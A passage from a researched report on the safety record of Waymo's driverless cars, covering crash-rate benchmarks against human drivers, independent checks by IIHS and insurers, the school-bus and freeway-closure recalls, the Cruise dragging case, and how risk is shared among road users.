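| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 92% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 93% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 74% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 82% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 82% |

Waymo drove almost four-fifths of the miles in its current record after the period that Kusano and colleagues studied, and the reductions held or improved. The earlier results are therefore unlikely to be due to luck or to the company choosing a good moment to publish. Rear-end collisions now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. An ADS can do less about these because the driver behind often causes them.

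### How to count human crashes

All these percentages depend on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads, which is harder to obtain than Waymo's own crash count. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, the order covered any physical contact with a driverless car, however slight. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

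Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes. NHTSA estimates that they fail to report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that cause injury. Comparing the raw counts is therefore misleading. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a 2026 paper, estimates 5.4 reported incidents per million miles for the American industry in 2025. Police records for 2022 contain 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. By these figures, automated cars would look about 60% worse than human drivers, mainly because their operators have to report even minor damage such as scratches.

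The 3.3 figure counts crashed vehicles per million miles, which is easy to confuse with crashes per million miles. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, or 1.9 per million miles, but these involved 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo's rate is the number of its own vehicles in crashes divided by the miles they drove, so it has to be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make any fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

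Waymo builds its human benchmark from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways in both the human data and its own. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. For injury crashes, it divides the human rate by 0.68 to account for the 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the estimate of injury crashes for human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so its human rates for those are probably a little too low.

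Waymo counts every crash in which another road user touches its car in traffic, regardless of fault. It points out that fault is a legal question, and counting only at-fault crashes would also miss most rear-end collisions caused by false braking.

Waymo acknowledges gaps in the benchmark. The available mileage data don't separate day from night, and crash rates are higher late at night. The human figures are averages that include drunk and distracted drivers and cars of all ages. Waymo says it cannot build a crash benchmark for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

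Driverless cars with no passengers also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its airbag crashes have fallen by 82%, the same as its injury crashes, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the result.

Hubbard found that nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in California had nobody in the car, so carrying a passenger one mile takes about 1.9 miles of driving. If Waymo's injury-crash rate per mile is 18% of the human rate, its rate per mile of passenger travel is about 34% of the human rate. For someone who would otherwise have driven their own car, switching to Waymo would therefore prevent about two-thirds of injury crashes, not four-fifths. Waymo compares better with ordinary taxis, because they also drive around empty.

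### Insurance claims and an outside count

Kusano and colleagues wrote their paper as Waymo employees, and Waymo employees also produce the company's public figures. *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the method, and anyone can download Waymo's crash list and mileage. Quartz reports that critics still want more independent evaluations. Researchers outside Waymo have tried several approaches that depend less on the company's choices.

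The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang (2026) summarises the results in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries, which were 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven vehicles in the same areas. The reductions were almost as large compared with recent models that have modern driver assistance, at 86% and 90%, so newer cars alone explain little of Waymo's advantage.

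Claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police. They also reflect who was responsible for the crash, because a driver who runs into a stationary Waymo will not usually have a valid claim against it. But there were only two injury claims where about 25 would be expected, so the exact interval for the reduction is wide, running from 71% to 99%. The study is also only partly independent, since Waymo collaborated on it.

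For IIHS's own count, Teoh and colleagues started with all 1,692 reports that companies filed under the federal order for Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the crash was not on a public road, the automation was off, or they did not consider the incident a crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side.

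They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736, or 22%, and counted both. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower. If seven more crashes with an unknown level of injury had all injured someone, that reduction would fall to about 72%.

This method avoids having to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, but it relies on judgement. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". These rates fall in the expected order, although the groups overlap a good deal.

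The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although IIHS's own summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected for human drivers, so the true rate there could have been anything from 87% lower to almost four times higher. Waymo, which had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

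San Francisco needs a different explanation. The next table compares the human injury-crash rates that Waymo and IIHS used, without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark, per million miles | IIHS benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two estimates of how often human drivers crash agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times that of IIHS. IIHS used the whole urban area, including its suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars work. Waymo's approach suits a city-centre taxi service better, but it also makes the company's cars look safer by comparison. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent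 police reporting may also explain some of the variation between cities.

The choice of rate changes the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco, with the correction for unreported crashes put back, would lower Waymo's advantage in injury crashes from 90% to about 64% there and from 82% to about 71% across all its cities.

IIHS could not confirm one of Waymo's results, an 86% reduction in cyclist injuries, and the only evidence for it so far comes from Waymo. IIHS found three reportable crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. These data show no improvement, but three crashes are far too few to show a problem either. The federal order also covers very minor contact with cyclists, which human drivers would seldom report.

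### What the mix of crashes shows

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) also studied all the companies that report to NHTSA, including those that publish no mileage. The paper examines whether automated cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang used a large language model to sort the federal reports into standard crash types, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

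Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are necessarily equal.

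These results fit Waymo's reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. They can't show that any fleet is safe, because a company that had three times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. The rear-end ratio would also look better if an ADS braked abruptly and other drivers hit it from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers. This suggests that the problem is not occurring at Waymo, though the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

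Jang's work also suggests caution about the IIHS method, because companies write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified this in only 7 when it relied on the company's description. The descriptions also didn't mention the airbag in 18% of crashes where one had gone off. Human readers may do better than the model, and IIHS took airbag data from a separate field in the reports, but the descriptions still came from an interested party.

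Jang found that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. This probably helps explain why IIHS found a larger reduction in injury crashes than in crashes overall.

### How independent the evidence is

Outside researchers have checked Waymo's definitions, benchmark and arithmetic, but every per-mile comparison above uses mileage that Waymo supplied. Overstating the mileage would make the cars look safer. But the 68% reduction that IIHS found would disappear only if the true distance were about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Waymo also reports mileage to California's regulators, so an error of that size would be hard to hide.

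Hiding serious crashes would also be difficult, because the federal order makes reporting compulsory and an injured person, a police officer or a passer-by with a phone may report the crash independently. Selective benchmarks are a more realistic concern, as San Francisco shows. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by five Waymo researchers including Scanlon and Kusano, proposes that companies publish their benchmarks before the results are known, justify the period they report on, and give independent researchers access to data. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes before driving enough miles to use it, which will make the benchmark harder to adjust later.

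This evidence is good enough to conclude that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on similar streets. Insurers, IIHS and Waymo used different records and assumptions, and all found a large reduction. The exact size of the reduction is less certain, and estimates between 70% and 85% for injury crashes are all defensible. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

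### Other companies' cars

Nobody can make the same calculation for other fleets, because the federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that, to their knowledge, only Waymo had released both crash data and detailed mileage for researchers to download. IIHS left every other company out of its rate comparison for the same reason.

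- **Tesla** may have included supervised driving in the 10 million autonomous miles it has announced. Its many crash reports for driver assistance are no help, because they concern a different system with a human driver. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, a paper from 2026, attributes Tesla's large share of those reports mainly to the number of its cars on the road.
- **Zoox**, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 incidents in the IIHS data, 10 of them serious enough to report to the police. Ten would be a good result over 10 million miles and a poor one over 1 million, and Zoox has not published the distance.
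- **Baidu** publishes its total autonomous distance. To turn that into a safety record, researchers would need a matching list of crashes, the share of the distance with no human driver on board, and a benchmark for Chinese cities. Its fleets in China and Dubai fall outside the American reporting order.

Combined figures for the industry do not fill the gap. The estimated rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while the distance driven roughly tripled. But the reporting threshold rose in June 2025, so some incidents that would have counted in 2024 no longer had to be reported. The mileage used in the estimate is also partly extrapolated. And because Waymo drives a large share of the miles, a good average could hide a small company's bad record.

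One company's results cannot stand in for another's. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and Waymo both ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023. They had different sensors, software and management, so Waymo's numbers would have been a poor basis for approving Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo there, although each had reported only about a million driverless miles or fewer. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's incidents serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

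IIHS recommends that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. It also wants a clearer format for crash reports, because reading hundreds of descriptions by hand will not be practical as fleets grow. Companies can collect mileage data easily, and without it the public can't tell whether a new company's vehicles are safe.

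### The next software version

Waymo's crash record combines data from every software version it has used since it began driverless service. Waymo says that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few crashes in each to analyse. Combining them is sensible for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but it doesn't isolate the safety of the current version or later ones, which passengers and pedestrians will encounter.

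In the paper on insurance pricing, Jang treats every software release as a sudden change in risk. Insurers normally rely on a driver's history because people change slowly, but an update can change overnight how thousands of cars drive. Jang's model estimates each city's crash rate as a weighted average of the city's own record and the average for the group of cities. Across four cities and 116 million miles, a city's own record received only 12% to 46% of the weight, so even Waymo's larger cities did not have enough data of their own to establish their crash rates.

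A bad software update could make serious-injury crashes much more frequent for weeks before crash records showed it. Suppose Waymo drives 32 million miles on a new version in eight weeks. At its past rate, it would expect 0.35 serious-injury crashes. If the update made them five times as frequent, it would expect 1.8, and there would still be a 17% chance of having none. Waymo would notice a general decline in its driving much sooner. It would normally expect about 21 injury crashes of any severity in those eight weeks, so a doubling to 42 would be obvious, although a rise to 26 could easily be chance.

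The federal reports could help outsiders watch for this. The report on the Tempe death, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, identifies the system as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". If Waymo published its mileage by version as well as by place, researchers could calculate a separate crash rate for each version. They would still have little warning of a rare fault with severe results, such as failing to detect a stationary lorry, especially on freeways, which Waymo's published comparison leaves out.

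## Recalls, investigations and suspensions after release

Most official action against Waymo since late 2025 has concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses or into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone, so none of those incidents counts in a crash rate. The best-known suspension of a robotaxi company, Cruise's in 2023, followed a serious injury, but the authorities objected mainly to what the car and the company did after the impact.

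### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the programmed response was to pull over. It drove about 20 feet at up to 7 mph with the woman trapped underneath.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but here moving was far more dangerous than staying put, and the car could not detect that. A human driver would probably have got out to look. In a crash count, the whole event appears as one collision started by someone else.

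California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and that they knew about the dragging but did not mention it.

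Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software. It later paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The software fault could be fixed, but a regulator that relies on a company's own reports can do little if the company omits information. The UN's new in-service rules will also rely on company reports.

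### School buses

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. The car hit nobody, but NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reasons that the fleet had very probably done the same thing before, because it was driving about two million miles a week.

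Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

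Waymo applies twelve criteria to each new version, including one on traffic rules, so this release had presumably passed them all. The problem was not apparent from the crash record either. When Waymo announced the recall that December, it also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That figure can be accurate despite the defect, because a car that passes a school bus will usually miss the children, and the few collisions that might occur would take years to show up in the statistics.

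The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles and asked the company to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but would not suspend service because it believed it had already fixed the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). No collisions and 12 police citations were reported.

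The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

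On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus safety. A recall query investigates whether a recall has worked. NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo responds that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

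Neither statement shows much about how well the fix worked. The fault was on the road for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period since then is far longer and the fleet has grown. Suppose there were 20 violations in the first 18 million miles and 30 in the next 120 million. Most would have come after the fix, yet the rate per mile would have fallen by more than three-quarters. NHTSA has withheld the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Waymo's reply is also weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if someone catches the violation. The later incidents do show that the fix didn't fully solve the problem.

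### How a software recall works

When a company owns its whole fleet and can update it remotely, a recall is mostly a legal record. Once the company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must file a public report with NHTSA giving the number of vehicles, the defect, the sequence of events and the remedy. NHTSA assigns the recall a number and can later check whether the remedy was adequate.

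In the school-bus case, Waymo's field safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October 2025, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. The company's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and Waymo filed the report eight days later. The filing required no further changes to the vehicles, but it was useful because the public learned the cause and NHTSA now has a specific promise to hold the company to.

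A company can also file a recall report before it has a repair. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. According to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure. These changes reduced the cars' operational design domain (ODD). Waymo had to amend its report once it had a permanent remedy.

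### Why it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked

A mechanic can replace a defective brake hose, and an inspector can test the new one. Engineers can test a software fix in a similar way by replaying the recorded encounters in a simulator and checking that the new version stays behind the bus. Passing shows that the software handles those encounters, but it is much weaker evidence that it would handle a bus on a bend or behind a lorry, because nobody can derive a general rule from a neural network's weights.

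To show with 95% confidence that a car fails to wait for a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, a fleet would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If it met 1,000 stopped school buses a week, that would take 30 school weeks, most of a school year. The company would probably have replaced the software several times by then, and results from one version may not hold for the next. In August 2025, Waymo's engineers changed the prediction software without intending to change how cars behave around school buses, and an existing feature then began to misfire.

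A fix also addresses one cause of a behaviour, while the authorities care about the behaviour whatever its cause. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars no longer prioritise keeping out of the way over waiting for a school bus. That may be true of the car in Austin on 12 January, which did stop, but a remote worker then gave it the wrong answer. Fixing that failure means changing how remote staff work or preventing one mistaken reply from overriding what the car's cameras show.

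### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems followed the same course, and the fix did not last. The April and May entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn counts come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes or construction zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
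| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about planned closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | |
| 9 November | 3 | California barred Waymo from its freeways two days later |

The cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and between the cones marking off a lane in the Bay Area. Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second problem resembles the school-bus fault. In both, the planner broke a rule it should always have followed because it gave more weight to another aim. Koopman and Widen's proposal to treat such rules as constraints is meant to prevent this.

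The June update was supposed to improve recognition, correct the priorities and slow the car down if it might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving first resumed on 25 June, according to Waymo's report, and it resumed more widely at the end of July. By then closed lanes were a known hazard in the sense of ISO 21448, so the company could not attribute the autumn incidents to an unforeseen hazard.

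On 9 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. At about the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 briefly used the shoulder as it tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing all the traffic behind them, known as a traffic break. On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, calling the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working, as KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports.

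Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and paused freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway service had been available in five of the company's operating areas. Its cars continue to run on ordinary streets. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, to return to California's freeways, the company must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

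None of the table's 24 entries involved a collision, but this is only limited reassurance. Even if the entries were independent trials, this record would be compatible with a collision risk as high as 12% per entry. They aren't independent, since several cars often made the same mistake at the same place on the same day. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers doesn't help here because it excludes freeways.

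On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo's only remedy was still to keep its vehicles off freeways, and in early December there was no sign of their return. The second concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view, as Claims Journal reports in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, so it again filed after the repair.

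### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The company said its peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If both drivers approached at 17 mph and braked at 7 m/s², the human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later, and a computer could plausibly react that much faster.

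But the comparison starts when the child appears, as tests with NIEON do, and assumes the same approach speed. Braking over the same distance, a car travelling at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. A driver who had slowed to 12 mph because of the school and the double-parked cars would have had plenty of room to stop, even with slower reactions.

In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, NHTSA announced that it would examine whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" in that earlier period, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it had kept to the speed limit. It is also investigating what the car did after the impact, which the Cruise case had shown to be important. The NTSB has opened its own investigation. The agencies could find that the car was going too fast for the street even if Waymo is right that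 it reacted better than a person would have.

### The ambulance in Austin

In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to move the car. If the delay had made a patient's injuries worse, the harm would have appeared in hospital records, not in a crash database. The hazard was already known, since San Francisco's fire department had complained of the same problem three years earlier and one of Waymo's release criteria covers impeding other traffic.

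In July, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison responded by calling on all self-driving companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews, and he planned meetings with the companies. Morrison said in an interview that crews heading to an emergency don't bring spare people to move a driverless car out of the way, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

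### A federal plan for rules on driving behaviour

In the same interview, Morrison announced rules on how driverless cars behave. NHTSA will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" such a car should have, then develop tests to measure them. It wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The plan is part of a wider effort to get more driverless cars on the road, which includes dropping requirements for brake pedals and mirrors in cars that people will not drive.

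Morrison wants objective standards, so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. That suits the American system, in which companies certify their own vehicles and need a test they can run themselves. The UN's approach is nearly the opposite, relying less on fixed tests and more on a safety case.

The school-bus cases show how much the details of a test would matter. The car in Atlanta would have passed a test that only checked whether it stopped for a stationary bus in the road, because it did stop at first. The test would have to run until the bus folds in its stop arm. To catch the Austin failure, it would also have to include the remote assistant, perhaps with a deliberately wrong answer. NHTSA could write both conditions into a rule now because both failures have happened, but it will have more difficulty writing tests for failures that nobody has seen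 yet.

A rule would still be better for everyone involved. At present, a company learns what NHTSA considers unacceptable when an investigation opens, and competitors have to infer the standard from another company's recall.

### Are the authorities overreacting?

One argument that these measures are too harsh is that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so keeping them off the road moves some passengers to a more dangerous alternative. Human drivers also break the same rules often. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin had a person at the wheel, and nobody proposed banning human drivers. On this view, the authorities are punishing the fleet for being easy to monitor, because it records everything and one company is responsible for all of it.

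Frequent recalls may be a good sign. AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) reports Waymo's view that the June recall showed a working safety process, because the company had found the problem, withdrawn its cars from freeways and told regulators before filing. The article also describes a company that discovers its blind spots only after incidents on the road, which fits the events of the autumn better, at least for construction zones.

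Other people rely on drivers to follow certain rules. A child who has learned that traffic stops for the school bus may cross without looking. A road worker may turn away from traffic because cones have closed the lane. A car that drives past the stop arm or into the coned-off lane removes a protection these people can't easily replace, even if it doesn't hit them. A software fault also repeats across a fleet in a way that one driver's mistake doesn't. Seven Waymos drove into closed lanes on one day in May, and a larger fleet with the same fault would have sent more.

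The disagreement over freeways depends on how often a Waymo car entering a closed lane would kill a worker. For a rough estimate, suppose the pause lasts 12 weeks and moves a million miles of freeway travel a week to human drivers, who cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The pause would then add at most 0.06 expected deaths, assuming Waymo's cars would have killed no one in ordinary freeway traffic. At the autumn rate, the cars would have entered closed lanes about 23 times during the pause. The pause therefore saves lives on balance if more than about one entry in 400 would kill a worker. Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below that, and 24 entries without a collision are too few to settle it.

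Because the balance is so uncertain, the severity of the response matters, and it has been fairly mild. NHTSA has not taken any of Waymo's cars off the road over the school bus incidents. California barred Waymo from freeways after two rounds of fixes had failed there, but did not restrict it on the streets where it has a good record. A ban on the whole service would be much easier to criticize as an overreaction. The case against the freeway ban would also be stronger if Waymo published its freeway mileage and crashes, because it could then show what Californians lose while its cars stay off freeways.

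## How risk is shared among road users

Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 60 in cars and 40 on foot. Driverless cars then replace the human-driven ones, and yearly deaths fall to 80, with 30 in cars and 50 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 20%, so the new cars have a positive risk balance, but pedestrian deaths have risen by 25%. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers total risk while raising it for some people.

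A group's share of deaths can rise without any risk being transferred to it. If deaths fell to 20 in cars and 35 on foot, pedestrians' share would rise from 40% to 64%, but fewer pedestrians would die than before. To detect a transfer, a regulator has to compare each group's deaths with its deaths under human driving.

### The case against relying on the total

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient for safety. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every person it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. They don't expect this to happen, but use the example to test whether anyone judges safety by the total alone. Few people would accept that fleet. The paper also quotes a less extreme case from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a vehicle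 kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians.

Groups that may bear more of the risk include road workers, children, older people, cyclists, people with disabilities, and people with darker skin or distinctive ethnic clothing. Risk can also move between generations. If a company releases a system that is worse than human drivers so that the system can learn from experience, today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of later ones.

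A car's overall crash rate can also be better than average even though one component makes it worse. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Suppose the average car has a crash rate of 1.0, and a new car with automatic emergency braking has a rate of 0.8 when a person drives it. If the same car has a rate of 0.9 when the computer drives, its maker can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement on the average car, although switching the computer on raises this car's crash rate by 12.5%. Waymo's results don't fit this pattern, since its advantage in insurance claims was almost as large when compared with only recent human-driven models.

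One possible fix is to keep a single total but give pedestrian deaths more weight. In the opening example, counting each of these deaths twice gives 140 before the change and 130 after it, so the change still looks like an improvement. The two totals match, at 180, only when the weight is three. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to any such weighting because it lets one group's gains outweigh another's losses. He prefers separate constraints like those he proposed with Widen, one of which would forbid any substantive increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users.

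### The case for counting everyone equally

People who judge safety by total deaths can reply that the new cars in the opening example save 20 lives a year, and that the people saved matter as much as the pedestrians who die. Most people both walk and ride in cars. Someone who does an average amount of each is 20% less likely to die with the new cars, and would choose them if they didn't know which kind of crash they might be in. The old split of 60 and 40 also has no special moral standing. It resulted from decades of decisions about roads, speed limits and the shape of bonnets, so it is odd to reject an improvement because it raises pedestrian deaths above 40.

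This argument is strong when the same people share the gains and the losses. It is weaker for people who are exposed to the cars but never ride in them, such as a child or someone too poor to use the service. Koopman describes a world in which affluent riders never die in robotaxis while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. About 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year. Tripling that number would give 21,000 deaths, far below the total of 39,000 road deaths in 2024, but people who only walk would have no reason to welcome the change.

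How much harm a ban on transfers would do depends on what else the developer could build. If the ten extra pedestrian deaths come from poor detection at night, a better sensor might bring the toll to 30 in cars and 40 on foot, which would settle the disagreement. If the only alternative is a design with 50 deaths in cars and 40 on foot, twenty more occupants would die to save ten pedestrians. A ban is easy to defend in the first case and hard in the second, so a regulator should ask which alternatives the company has tried before accepting a transfer.

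### What the injury records show

Waymo's crash record shows no transfer of risk from occupants to people outside the car. Over the same miles, human drivers would have had 201 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, while Waymo had 24, or 88% fewer. Waymo had about 81% fewer injury crashes of all other kinds, so the reduction was slightly larger for vulnerable road users.

The counts are small, but chance is unlikely to have reversed the result. The exact 95% intervals for the reduction are 84% to 97% for pedestrians, 74% to 94% for cyclists and 63% to 92% for motorcyclists, though IIHS could not confirm the result for cyclists.

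These figures cover injuries, not deaths, and they count all pedestrians as one group. If wheelchair users made up 1% of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected of human drivers, about one crash would have involved a wheelchair user. Three of Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes could have involved wheelchair users, about three times the expected number, and the overall pedestrian figure would be the same. The figures also exclude freeways, so they can't show whether the cars that drove into closed lanes have raised the risk to road workers.

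The number of robotaxis on the road also affects people who never ride in one. If a new system causes 20% fewer injuries per mile but is so cheap that people travel 25% more, the number of injuries stays the same. Waymo replies that driving would have to rise by over 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. The margin is larger for the miles it takes over from human drivers. At its reported injury-crash rate, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each of those miles before injury crashes increased. A company whose system was only slightly safer than human drivers could not make this argument.

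### Ordinary driving distributes risk

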